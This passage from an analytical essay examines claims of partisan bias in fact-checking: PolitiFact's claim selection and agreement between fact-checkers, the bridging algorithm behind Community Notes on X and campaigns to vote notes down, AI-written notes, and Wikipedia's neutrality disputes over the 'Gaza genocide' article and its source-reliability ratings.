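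Trump's 209 poor ratings out of 297 are just as ambiguous, even if every rating was right. If PolitiFact was equally likely to check his true and false statements, about 70 per cent of what he said was false. If it was eight times as likely to check a false one, the figure drops to 23 per cent. PolitiFact looks for claims that sound wrong, so the first assumption is certainly mistaken, but nobody knows how much more likely it was to check a false statement than a true one.

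Selection also varies between organisations. Lee and colleagues found that 29 per cent of articles from Snopes, a site that began by investigating internet rumours, rated a claim True or Mostly True, compared with 11 per cent at PolitiFact. The most likely reason is that Snopes puts more of its effort into confirming claims.

An equal quota of false verdicts for each party would not solve the problem. Suppose party A now makes 400 false claims and party B still makes 200, and the checkers agree to publish 20 false verdicts against each. They would catch 5 per cent of A's false claims and 10 per cent of B's, and readers would see equal totals even though A made twice as many false claims. An equal quota of checks would distort the comparison less. If the checkers examined 40 claims from each party, with the same preference for false claims, about 29 of A's checked claims would be false, compared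 with 20 of B's. But the quota would still hide how many more dubious claims A had made.

Fact-checkers could measure honesty by checking a random sample of all the factual claims in, say, a set of debates and speeches. But to reliably distinguish a party that is wrong 20 per cent of the time from one that is wrong 25 per cent of the time, they would need about 1,100 claims from each. PolitiFact said in 2020 that it generally published two to six checks each weekday, so this would take it more than a year, and most of the articles would confirm things that no reader had doubted.

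The audits do show where PolitiFact directs its attention, which is a fair question. If PolitiFact follows its rule of checking the party in power more often, Democrats should get more of the checks when a Democrat is president. Comparing the checks made during each party's years in office would test the rule better than counting only those made during a Republican presidency.

### Do fact-checkers agree with one another?

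If ratings were mostly a matter of opinion, two organisations that checked the same claim would often reach different verdicts. Inter-rater agreement is the rate at which independent judges give the same item the same rating.

Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker on statements by the 2016 presidential candidates. Only about one statement in ten was checked by both. The two teams followed the same campaign but mostly chose different claims, so news value evidently leaves editors a lot of freedom in choosing what to check.

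An early draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), put agreement on the shared claims at 0.52 on a scale called Cohen's kappa. Kappa removes the agreement that luck alone would produce. If two raters agree on a share *p* of items and would agree on a share *c* by chance,

κ = (*p* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*).

If *c* is 50 per cent, for instance, raters must agree on 76 per cent of items to score 0.52. The draft called this score far too low for social science. The published version was more favourable, saying that the two organisations agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on ambiguous claims in between.

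Lee and colleagues got a more encouraging result with far more data. They collected 11,639 articles from Snopes and 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between January 2016 and August 2022, and used software to find claims that appeared in both. Of 749 matches, 521 had identical ratings, and the researchers then read the other 228.

| Reason for different ratings | Cases |
|---|---|
| Snopes has extra categories, such as Satire or Scam | 98 |
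| The organisations focused on different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes had found a claim unproven and PolitiFact found it false | 13 |
| Real contradiction | 1 |

The figure of one contradiction in 749 depends on a generous definition. The 57 mismatched pairs should not count against either organisation. In one of them, Snopes confirmed that five people had died in the Capitol riot while PolitiFact rejected a claim that only one had. The 98 differences in labels are mostly harmless too. With both groups excluded, the organisations gave identical ratings to 521 of the remaining 594 claims, or 88 per cent. But the 59 differences in focus include a claim about a congressional pay raise, which Snopes rated False and PolitiFact Mostly False. The two agreed on all the facts but differed over how much credit to give for the office budgets. A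 reader who wants to know how strict a fact-checker is would count that as a disagreement.

The two studies also covered different material. Lim's study used statements by presidential candidates, who choose their words carefully and often say things that are technically defensible. Many of the claims that reach Snopes are viral rumours, and a fabricated rumour is easy to rate. Fact-checkers do not always work independently, either. PolitiFact's reporters begin by reading what others have found, and when PolitiFact rated a rumour about the rapper DMX and a Covid vaccine, it cited the Snopes article from three days earlier. Some of the agreement must come from fact-checkers relying on each other's work.

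Middle ratings cause the most trouble because they require a judgment about importance as well as fact. PolitiFact defines Half True as "partially accurate" and Mostly False as having "an element of truth", and both phrases could describe the pay-raise claim. Wagner warned in 2019 that the two categories were not clearly distinct and predicted that outsiders would find them hardest to reproduce. The application PolitiFact submitted a year later still used both phrases. Position on the scale also contributes, because a rater who is slightly too harsh or too lenient can move a middling claim in either direction, while a plainly true one can only move down.

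This weakens the conservative audits further. They count everything rated "Mostly False or worse", so their cutoff is the boundary Wagner thought least reliable. A small partisan lean among editors would also do the most harm there and be hardest to notice.

### Objections to the verdicts, and the replies

The political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler made the best-known academic case against fact-checking in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013). They argued that fact-checkers treat political facts as unambiguous when many are open to honest dispute, which makes a politician who interprets the evidence differently look like a liar. They also objected that a checker may give one rating to a statement that contains several facts, or rate a prediction before anyone can know how it will turn out.

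The one contradiction that Lee and colleagues found illustrates their concern. Ben Carson, a Republican politician, wrote in 2014 that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes and PolitiFact both checked whether he had said this about illegal immigrants who vote. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True. PolitiFact thought it could mean any American and rated the claim Mostly False. More research would not have helped, because they disagreed about what the same sentence meant.

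Michelle Amazeen, a communication researcher, replied to Uscinski and Butler in 2015. She conceded that fact-checkers make judgment calls but pointed out that different organisations had rated political advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 campaigns consistently. Marietta and colleagues found less consistency on bigger subjects in a 2015 study of three fact-checkers, summarised by Lee and colleagues. The fact-checkers agreed about the existence of climate change but disagreed about the national debt, and only PolitiFact assessed the influence of racism. Uscinski and Butler seem to be right about broad or loosely worded claims, but much less so about specific ones, such as whether Congress raised its own pay.

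However, agreement among fact-checkers does not rule out a shared bias. If most of them have similar politics, they may agree partly for that reason. Some critics therefore compare how journalists treat similar statements from opposite sides. *Fact-Checking the Fact-Checking Industry*, from the R Street Institute, a right-of-centre think tank, complains that a false statement by Trump drew instant condemnation, while a search turned up only two critical fact-checks of an equally false one by Kamala Harris. Comparing similar statements is a better method than a tally, but the critic chose this pair, so it may be as unrepresentative as a single hand-picked claim.

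A stronger test replaces the fact-checkers with a politically balanced group of ordinary people. Mosleh and colleagues did this in their study of Twitter suspensions after the 2020 election. They had used ratings from professional fact-checkers, whom conservatives had accused of bias, to find that Trump's supporters shared news from less reliable sites. They repeated the analysis with ratings from the balanced group, which Reason describes as 970 Republicans and Democrats. Trump's supporters still shared more from low-quality sites, Tech Policy Press reports.

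This is good evidence that liberal fact-checkers did not just invent the asymmetry, but it does not clear them of bias. The panel rated whole news sites, not individual claims, and people may mark down a site because they have never heard of it. The study also concerned Twitter users in one election, while PolitiFact's critics mostly complain about how it treats politicians.

### How fact-checkers lost Republicans

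In a Pew Research Center survey from February and March 2019, half of Americans thought that fact-checkers dealt fairly with all sides, and 48 per cent thought that they favoured one (Walker and Gottfried, 2019, *Republicans far more likely than Democrats to say fact-checkers tend to favor...*). Political Wire's *Most Republicans Say Fact Checkers Are Biased* (2019) gives the breakdown by party.

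| | Favour one side | Deal fairly with all sides |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 70% | 28% |
| Independents | 47% | 51% |
| Democrats | 29% | 69% |

The question covered fact-checking by "news outlets and other organizations", so some Republicans may have been thinking of CNN and not of PolitiFact.

One possible turning point came in December 2016, when Facebook began using fact-checkers to review viral posts. The programme had reached ten countries by April 2018, according to Poynter (2018). PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter* explains that Facebook, and later TikTok, flagged suspicious posts, PolitiFact rated them, and the companies decided what to do about them. Someone who disliked a fact-check could no longer simply ignore it, because the verdict could affect how many people saw a post. Vinhas and Bastos (2023), in *The weird governance of fact checking and the politics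 of content moderation*, write that platforms' policies had turned fact-checkers into "unwitting online content managers". Facebook also paid for the work, and in 2020 PolitiFact listed it as one of two organisations that had supplied more than 5 per cent of PolitiFact's revenue the year before.

Republicans disliked enforcement. In a later Pew survey, 71 per cent of them disapproved of social media companies labelling elected officials' posts as inaccurate or misleading, while 73 per cent of Democrats approved, according to Roll Call's *Republicans dislike social media fact-checking, Democrats welcome it, survey says* (2020). But the survey measured opinions about platforms, not fact-checkers. To show that the Facebook programme damaged fact-checkers' reputation, a pollster would need to have asked the 2019 question before December 2016 as well. The programme also began within weeks of Trump's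 election, and his frequent bad ratings could have turned his supporters against fact-checkers even without it.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced in January 2025 that it would end its US fact-checking programme and replace it with notes written by users. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said that the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they had created. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the fact-checkers' own biases had shown in what they chose to check and how, and that the programme had fact-checked too much legitimate political speech.

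The fact-checkers answered that they had never removed anybody's post. They said Meta had written the rules and set the penalties, so Meta was responsible for any censorship. Angie Holan, the IFCN's director, blamed Meta's decision on political pressure from the incoming administration and its supporters. NewsBusters' *PolitiFact Uses Pope Francis's Death To Defend Its Existence* (2025) noted, in a somewhat irritated tone, that PolitiFact's editor, Katie Sanders, was still criticising the decision in April.

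Each side is partly right. PolitiFact's published terms support the fact-checkers' account of who set the penalties, but the fact-checkers had accepted money for ratings that they knew could trigger those penalties. Zuckerberg was right that Republicans distrusted fact-checkers, but the polls cannot show that bias was the reason. His timing, less than two weeks before Trump returned to office, also makes a political motive hard to dismiss. Enthusiasm was fading among Democrats too. Axios' *America's fact fight fades* cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 58 per cent of them supported government restrictions on false information online, down from 70 per cent two years earlier. It also reports that the number of fact-checking sites worldwide had begun to fall, after growing by 140 per cent between 2016 and 2022.

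### Correcting people who distrust the checker

A fact-check can change what people believe without improving their opinion of the fact-checker. In the worked example based on Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, the reader who was most confident in the claim came to doubt both the claim and the arbiter.

Experiments with warning labels support the same conclusion. In a 2024 paper, Cameron Martel and David Rand combined 21 experiments in which 14,133 people judged true and false news posts, some with labels saying that fact-checkers had found them false. The labels reduced belief in false headlines by about 28 per cent on average, and by about 13 per cent among the people who trusted fact-checkers least.

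Corrections have limits unrelated to trust. A review by Lee and colleagues cites two analyses of earlier experiments, which found that a correction works less well when it comes long after the falsehood. Researchers disagree about whether it is better to warn people beforehand or correct them afterwards. Most of the evidence in the review favours correction, but a study of vaccine conspiracy theories found that warnings worked better.

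Trust may matter more for whether people see a correction. Researchers show the label to everyone in an experiment, but outside it, people who think PolitiFact is partisan are unlikely to visit its website. Facebook's programme could show them PolitiFact's verdicts anyway, but The Daily Campus' *PolitiFact editor in chief gives fact checking tips at UConn* (2026) confirms that PolitiFact lost that partnership in 2025. It probably lost many of its most sceptical readers at the same time.

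## Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree: Community Notes

Community Notes on X leaves the verdict to ordinary users, whereas readers who distrust PolitiFact's editors have no say in its ratings. Volunteers write the notes and other volunteers rate them. A note appears beneath a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful, an approach called bridging. Twitter, as X was then called, started the programme in January 2021, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar ones. X says its staff cannot edit notes, and it publishes the algorithm and the data so that anyone can audit the results.

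### How the algorithm finds agreement

The algorithm does not know which party anyone supports. It estimates each rater's viewpoint from the ratings alone, placing people who like and dislike the same notes close together on a line. A rating of "Helpful" counts as 1, "Somewhat Helpful" as 0.5 and "Not Helpful" as 0. The algorithm then looks for the values that best reproduce all the ratings with this formula, as Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, set it out:

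predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The last term is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides, so it accounts for the ratings people give because a note suits their politics. The note's helpfulness score is the approval left over, and X's basic rule has required that score to exceed 0.40.

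Suppose two groups of raters, equal in size and equally lenient, have viewpoints of +1 and −1, and the overall mean is 0.5. The first group's average rating of a note is then 0.5 + *h* + *v*, and the second group's is 0.5 + *h* − *v*, where *h* is the note's helpfulness and *v* is its viewpoint. Adding the two equations shows that *h* is the average of the two groups' ratings minus 0.5, and subtracting the second from the first shows that *v* is half the difference between the ratings.

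| First group's rating | Second group's rating | Helpfulness | Viewpoint | Above 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.00 | Yes |
| 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.08 | Yes |

In this example, the size of the groups does not affect a note's helpfulness. If nine raters in ten belonged to the first group, the note in the top row would have a plain average of 0.90, but its helpfulness would still be zero. The bottom row shows that the rule also does not require maximum equal approval, the answer that opposing groups approve of equally and as highly as possible.

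The real calculation adds regularisation, a penalty that pulls estimates towards zero when there are few ratings. The penalty is five times as heavy on helpfulness as on viewpoint, so the algorithm tends to attribute ratings to viewpoint when either could explain them. A note's viewpoint must also be between -0.5 and 0.5, a test that the note in the top row fails too. The system then applies further models and filters. In practice a note needs about ten ratings, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the programme at X's parent company.

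Because the data are public, Andreou and Sirivianos could test the formula against X's decisions. In one fit, their helpfulness estimates ranked a published note above a rejected one about 99 times in 100.

### Do both parties trust notes more than professional flags?

Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, showed 36 posts, half of them misleading, to 1,810 Americans balanced by party. One group saw only the posts. For the others, each misleading post carried either a flag saying that expert fact-checkers had found it misleading, the same flag credited to community fact-checkers, or a real community note explaining what was wrong.

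Participants rated their trust in the notes at 0.63 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 for the expert flags and 0.57 for the community flags. Attributing a flag to the community did not increase trust, so the notes' higher rating probably came from their explanations. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) points out that the experiment did not include explanations written by professionals. The result therefore does not show that people would trust a note more than a paragraph from PolitiFact, whose articles explain their verdicts at length.

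Notes also did not narrow the gap between the parties. Joe Biden's supporters rated them 0.68 and Donald Trump's 0.58, a slightly wider gap than for all three kinds of fact-check combined. Both sides trusted notes more than expert flags. But when a misleading post suited the participants' own politics, which gave them the most reason to resist a correction, replacing the flag with a note raised trust by 6.4 points among Biden's supporters and only 2.3 among Trump's.

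### Republicans still get more notes

Renault and colleagues found that Republicans' posts drew 2.3 times as many flags as Democrats' posts. They analyzed 218,382 notes proposed on English-language posts between January 2023 and June 2024, and estimated each poster's party mainly from the accounts that person followed.

Republicans wrote 60 per cent of the posts on which volunteers proposed notes. Of the 19,569 notes that raters found helpful, 70 per cent were on Republicans' posts. That share was highest on health, at 82 per cent, and lowest on the economy, at 64 per cent. Raters approved 10.4 per cent of the notes proposed on Republicans' posts and 6.8 per cent of those on Democrats' posts. Volunteers proposed 1,011 notes on Biden's posts, for instance, and raters approved only 13.

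The rise in the Republican share from 60 to 70 per cent is the most informative result, because the share should have fallen if Democratic volunteers had merely been harassing Republicans. Raters from the other side should have blocked many of those notes. The size of the imbalance is less certain, since the ratio fell from 2.3 to 2.1 or 1.7 when the researchers used only one of their two methods based on whom people follow.

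The raters are also volunteers, and Andreou and Sirivianos found that a small minority of them cast most of the ratings. Conservatives who rate many notes may trust mainstream sources more than other conservatives do. A Republican who rejects PolitiFact's verdicts could reasonably ask whether these raters represent people like him.

### Late notes and missing notes

Reaching agreement takes time. X holds every note back for at least 30 minutes to gather ratings, and for up to three hours if a statistical model predicts that the note will lose its helpful status. In R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covered September 2025 to March 2026, the median wait for a verdict was about six hours. Research cited by Miller and colleagues found that reposts fall by 46 per cent once a note appears, but by then many people have already seen the post. *X could soon alert you when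 a post you liked or reposted* (Mehrotra, 2026) reported that X was working on alerts for people who had liked, reposted or replied to a post before it got a note. X's chatbot, Grok, is much faster, and nobody has to agree with its replies before they appear. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that these replies usually come before helpful notes but typically reach few people.

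Most notes never get a verdict. In the autumn of 2026, 88 per cent had the status "Needs More Ratings", a share that had been fairly stable for three years, according to DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*. X displays only notes that call a post misleading, so a note confirming a true post cannot appear even if everyone finds it helpful. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify and found that only 3.3 per cent carried a visible note. Many of the posts needed no correction, since Grok found about half of those it ruled on to be true. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, but readers saw none of them.

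The agreement rule's drawbacks are greatest for the most divisive claims. Renée DiResta, who studies election rumours, describes one case in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). During the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election, a right-wing influencer took screenshots of the Associated Press website as it updated its totals. He and others presented the changing numbers as evidence of fraud against the candidate Spencer Pratt, and Elon Musk, who owns X, amplified the claim. The AP, the governor and law enforcement disputed it, and fact-checkers quickly published their findings. People and AI systems proposed notes, but none got the ratings needed to be shown. DiResta reports this failure even though she has supported the programme since 2022 and thinks it can reach people who dismiss official corrections.

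A correction about vote counting relies on election officials and news agencies, and raters may disagree about whether to believe them. The algorithm cannot represent that disagreement if it divides members of the same party. Suppose half of each group in the worked example trusts election officials and rates a note 1, while the other half does not and rates it 0. Both groups then average 0.5, so the note's helpfulness and viewpoint are both zero. The algorithm therefore scores it as a mediocre note, although half the raters thought it excellent.

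Andreou and Sirivianos found signs of this by refitting the model to 212.9 million ratings with a second line of disagreement, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5 per cent of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, but only 11.7 per cent of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may simply have been worse. Adding the second line would reveal this disagreement but wouldn't get these notes published, because their estimated helpfulness was low in both versions of the model. X would still have to decide whether a correction needs the approval of people who distrust its sources.

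### How a small group can block a note

Any rule that gives both sides a veto is open to organised obstruction. In the worked example, the helpfulness of the note that everyone rates 0.95 falls below 0.40 once 11 per cent of one group, or just over 5 per cent of all raters, agree to rate it 0 instead. Getting a one-sided note published is much harder, because the opposing group's average rating would have to exceed 0.80.

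The example leaves out X's filters against unreliable raters. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) used more realistic simulations and still found that bad raters could cripple the system when they made up 5 to 20 per cent of all raters, depending on how polarised the others were. Coordinated raters could suppress the notes they targeted while leaving most others untouched.

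People have organized campaigns to vote down notes on X. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes one by Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers. The channel's owner had posted an unfounded claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine, and a note refuting it earned helpful status in about three hours. The channel then urged subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and within about a day it had disappeared from the post. The Tow Center, a journalism research group, found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and another. The timing suggests that the campaign worked, though later raters could have turned against the note on their own. In March 2025 X began using sudden bursts of ratings to predict whether a note would keep its status, but the prediction can only delay a note, not restore one that a campaign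 has already brought down.

### AI systems now write most of the notes people see

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, though humans still do all the rating. A new system must first submit 50 trial notes, which software checks for broken links, abuse and opinion. Its daily quota then depends on how raters judge its notes, up to a maximum of 500.

In the first seven months, AI systems wrote 7.4 per cent of notes, according to the R Street Institute. Readers saw 18.0 per cent of the AI notes and 8.9 per cent of the human notes. X supplies the AI systems with posts on which users have already requested a note, so the higher rate does not prove that the AI notes were better written. The AI notes did not shorten the wait for a verdict.

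X's own system, the Community Writer, soon outgrew the rest. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 it wrote 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of those that readers saw. By September, six accounts running it were producing 55 per cent of visible notes. According to DiResta, it was not clear that X operated these accounts until the company's engineers published their paper. DiResta argues that X has taken back much of the power it had given to users.

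Miller and colleagues reply that the Community Writer obeys the same quotas as any other AI writer, that its code is public, and that raters can reject whatever it proposes. They credit AI writers with an 86 per cent increase in the number of notes shown each day. The quotas, public code and raters do constrain X, but it has advantages that outsiders lack. It does not have to pay for Grok or for access to posts on X, and in June it could afford to draft about 240,000 notes to get about 3,600 published. X promises not to edit notes, but it now writes most of the ones its users see, which gives it much more influence over selection.

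X also optimises the Community Writer directly for approval. It trained one of the writing models on notes that people had found helpful. Another model selects posts likely to get a helpful note, and a third deletes notes with poor early ratings. This saves volunteers' time, since the system used only 22 per cent of all ratings. But software that learns where agreement is likely may also avoid disputes like the one in Los Angeles, where people most needed a correction.

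### Meta's version

Meta introduced its own notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in 2025, using the same principle, after dropping professional fact-checkers in the United States. University of Notre Dame's *Facebook Community Notes* explains that Meta looks for agreement among contributors who normally disagree, and uses only their past ratings of notes to identify them.

The midterm elections of November 2026 were the programme's first national test. For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes that Meta had published over the preceding month and used an AI model to sort them by subject. About a quarter, 1,669, concerned US politics. Some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not allowed its professional fact-checkers to flag. Many others offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of fact-checks,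 so requiring agreement among raters evidently did not keep opinion out.

Outsiders cannot tell whether Meta's notes treat the parties equally. According to a public comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, the company had published neither its algorithm nor its ratings. The Board said in March 2026 that Meta had promised to release data comparable to X's. By November, Mantzarlis had found only a page linking to about 40 recent notes. Nobody outside the company can repeat Renault and colleagues' study using Facebook notes, because Meta has not released the rejected notes or the ratings.

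### Agreement and truth

A high score means that people with opposing viewpoints found a note helpful, which is good evidence that both sides will accept it. But no term in the formula measures accuracy, so if both sides shared a mistaken belief, a note repeating it could pass and a note correcting it could fail.

Published notes have nevertheless been accurate where researchers have checked them. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about Covid-19 and vaccines in which 97 per cent were entirely accurate, though it covered only one subject and predates AI systems writing notes designed to win raters' approval. One reason for the accuracy may be that raters want evidence. According to research cited by Andreou and Sirivianos, the odds that a rater finds a note helpful are 2.33 times as high if it links to an outside source. Those sources include professional fact-checkers, so the notes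 depend partly on the organisations that Meta stopped paying.

Disagreement among raters is weaker evidence that a note is false than agreement is that it is true. The AP and the authorities supported the corrections in Los Angeles, but the corrections were not shown because too few raters on one side accepted them. Readers may then wrongly assume that a post without a note is accurate. In an experiment that Andreou and Sirivianos describe, putting warnings on some false headlines made the false headlines without warnings seem more accurate.

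## Settling neutrality disputes in public: Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors have to settle disputes over neutrality by argument, citing published sources and written rules. They do this on pages that anyone can read, and the arguments stay on file for years. A volunteer on Community Notes, by contrast, can vote a note down without defending the decision.

### The neutrality rule and how editors apply it

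The English Wikipedia adopted its policy of writing from a "neutral point of view" in February 2001. Risker, a volunteer who worked on a shorter version for other languages, says in *A global standard for Neutral Point of View* (2026) that it was the site's first policy. Editors must fairly and proportionately represent all the significant views that reliable sources have published on a subject.

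Wikipedia's principle of due weight gives each view space in proportion to how common it is in reliable sources, not among editors or the public. The article on the Earth therefore leaves out modern belief in a flat Earth, however many readers hold it. Applying the same test to every view is a form of equal treatment and guards against false balance, but the result depends on which sources editors accept as reliable.

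Other rules govern wording. Editors should state undisputed facts plainly and attribute opinions to the people who hold them. An article should not call genocide evil, for example, but it may report who has called it that. If reliable sources seriously contradict one another, editors should treat the competing assertions as opinions.

Someone who objects to a Wikipedia article starts on its public talk page, where editors discuss the article. If they cannot agree, one of them can open a request for comment to invite other volunteers into the discussion. An uninvolved editor later closes it by judging which position had the most support and the best grounding in policy. Wikipedians call a contribution to such a discussion a "!vote", using a programmer's symbol for "not", because the outcome is not supposed to depend on numbers alone. The highest body in this system is the Arbitration Committee,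 a panel of about 15 volunteers elected by other editors. It mainly judges how editors behave, so it can ban someone for misconduct but does not normally decide what an article should say.

### How the article "Gaza genocide" got its name

On 29 December 2023 an editor created an article called "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza". Within a week an administrator had limited editing to experienced editors, as is usual for articles on the Arab–Israeli conflict. A discussion about a new title opened on 3 May 2024, with three options: "Gaza genocide question", "Gaza genocide accusation" and "Gaza genocide".

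Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia Editors Title Article “Gaza Genocide”* (2024) describes the arguments, though it gives most of its space to critics of the outcome. Supporters of the shortest title cited scholars who said their field had reached a consensus. They also cited a Brookings poll in which a third of Middle East scholars called Israel's actions genocide and 41 per cent chose "major war crimes akin to genocide". The poll was poor evidence of a consensus on the word, since two-thirds of the scholars had not chosen it. Supporters also argued that using a phrase as a title does not mean endorsing it, just as the title "Extraterrestrial life" does not assert that aliens exist. Opponents answered that many academics rejected the charge and that readers would take the bare word as a verdict.

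Joe Roe, an archaeologist at the University of Bern, closed the discussion in July and found a "rough consensus" for "Gaza genocide". He counted 23 editors for "question", 26 for "accusation" and 32 for "genocide", though some had backed more than one option. When another editor questioned the result, Roe put the split at about 31 for "genocide" against 27 for the other two combined. He discounted comments that merely denied there was a genocide, because they did not engage with policy.

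Thirty-one out of 58 is 53 per cent, which most outsiders would call a narrow majority. Roe's discounting followed the rules, but in such a close discussion it gave one volunteer's judgment a great deal of influence.

Critics pointed out that a parallel article was still called "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Hamas-led attack on Israel". An editor experienced in moderating the topic replied that this might be consistent if scholars used the word "genocide" for Israel's campaign but not for the Hamas attack. Equal treatment would mean judging both titles by the same test, but editors had not finished doing so because the discussion about renaming the Hamas article had stalled.

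### Jimmy Wales objects

In July 2024 the article opened by saying that experts, governments and UN agencies had accused Israel of genocide. Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025) observed that by November 2025 it described the "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" in Wikipedia's own voice. The claim that a title only names a phrase had helped win the 2024 discussion, but it could not justify the new wording. Editors now relied on a longer list of findings, including one by a UN commission of inquiry.

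Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, told a television interviewer that the article was "one of the worst Wikipedia entries" he had seen in a long time. On 2 November he wrote on its talk page that it took sides in an ongoing controversy, contrary to policy. According to Gizmodo, he suggested opening the article by reporting that some bodies had made the charge and others had rejected it.

Some news outlets wrongly reported that Wales had locked the article. Bri, Oltrepier and Smallbones (2025) explain in *Jimbo's book, an argument about genocide, and a train of shame* that an administrator called ScottishFinnishRadish had locked it five days earlier, and that Wales no longer had an administrator's powers. The Wikimedia Foundation described Wales as one of hundreds of thousands of editors.

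The editors treated Wales as a fellow editor. The first to reply said that the wording came from dozens of hours of discussion. Another asked why the partisan opinions of governments should count as much as those of largely impartial UN bodies and human rights scholars. Wales answered, "Because that's what neutrality demands," and said that major governments, analysts and NGOs were all debating the issue. These exchanges come from an unfinished draft for The Signpost, the volunteers' newspaper, and Wales warned that the draft might misrepresent his views.

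Both sides could cite the policy. Its due weight rule supports the editors on how much space to give each view, because a government's denial carries less weight than a body of scholarship. Wales had a better case on attribution, provided that a substantial number of reliable sources, and not just governments with a stake in the matter, rejected the charge. The main disagreement was over whether enough sources did, which no procedure can settle without somebody's judgment.

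Wales also drew criticism from outside Wikipedia. The Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights group, called him "unfit to comment" on the article, accusing him of ideological bias and of ignoring a broad consensus among genocide scholars, human rights organisations and UN experts (CAIR, 2025).

A year later the article still opened with the sentence he had objected to. Wikipedia's most famous editor had been unable to change it, which is good evidence that the volunteers were independent, though not that they were right.

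### Do the source ratings import a slant?

Since 2018 the English Wikipedia has kept a public list rating sources that editors often argue about. Volunteers set the ratings through open discussion. The New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and CNN are "generally reliable", while National Review and Salon are in a middle category. The Daily Wire, on the right, and Daily Kos, on the left, are "generally unreliable". Editors have "deprecated" the Daily Mail, Newsmax and Occupy Democrats, prohibiting nearly all use of them. A few sites, including Breitbart News, are also on a spam blacklist. Baigutanova and colleagues (2023) found that once editors had deprecated or blacklisted a source, the median lifespan of a citation to it fell by more than two-thirds.

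Larry Sanger, the other co-founder, left Wikipedia in 2002 and has become its best-known critic. He and many conservatives argue that the ratings introduce a political slant before anyone starts writing an article. The arithmetic supports them up to a point. Suppose that 50 left-leaning and 50 right-leaning outlets cover a dispute, and that 90 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second take the left's view, so the outlets are evenly divided overall. If editors rate 40 of the left-leaning outlets as reliable but only 20 of the right-leaning ones, 38 of the 60 reliable outlets, or 63 per cent, would be expected to take the left's view. An editor who applied due weight perfectly would then give that view nearly two-thirds of the space.

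Excluding the 30 right-leaning outlets would be biased if they were as accurate as the outlets that editors kept. If they made far more errors, editors would be applying the rule as intended. Counting the left- and right-wing outlets on the list cannot show which is true, just as counting false ratings cannot show that PolitiFact is biased. Defenders point out that editors have also deprecated left-wing sites, and that anyone can read the discussions. This disproves the claim that editors exclude only conservative outlets, but it does not show that they apply the same standard to both sides. To test that, someone would have to check the accuracy of a random sample of stories from each outlet without knowing which outlet published them.

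The ratings have also changed who edits. The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson (2023) argued that Wikipedia came to firmly oppose pseudoscience and conspiracy theories partly because editors who were friendlier to such material left. He grouped supporters of conservatism with those editors. An encyclopedia probably becomes more accurate when people who believe in conspiracy theories leave, but if conservatives leave too, it is harder to persuade other conservatives that their side was heard.

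In June 2024 editors lowered their reliability rating for the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a Jewish organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. After a discussion among 120 editors, they rated it generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict but still accepted it as a source on antisemitism where Israel and Zionism were not involved. More than 40 Jewish organisations criticised the decision. The Foundation replied that it does not intervene in how volunteers classify sources.

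Sanger took his campaign onto Wikipedia itself, and in June 2026 the volunteers banned him from the English edition. *An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026) reports that he was accused of rallying his 90,000 followers on X to support a proposed group called WikiProject Intellectual Diversity. ScottishFinnishRadish, again the administrator who closed the discussion, found a clear consensus that Sanger had recruited outsiders and was not there to build the encyclopedia. Many editors also feared that he was calling for people to expose the identities of anonymous volunteers, who in some countries can be imprisoned if they are identified.

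An editor called Randy Kryn disagreed, arguing that Sanger had a clean disciplinary record, that his one formal proposal had failed, and that a reprimand and a short ban would have been enough. Milder penalties, such as restricting him to work on articles, had some support but no consensus. The rule against recruiting voters is sensible, since a discussion that anyone can flood is worthless. But expelling Sanger would hardly reassure readers who already suspected Wikipedia of silencing conservatives, because he was making the same complaint.

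### The ADL report and the House inquiry

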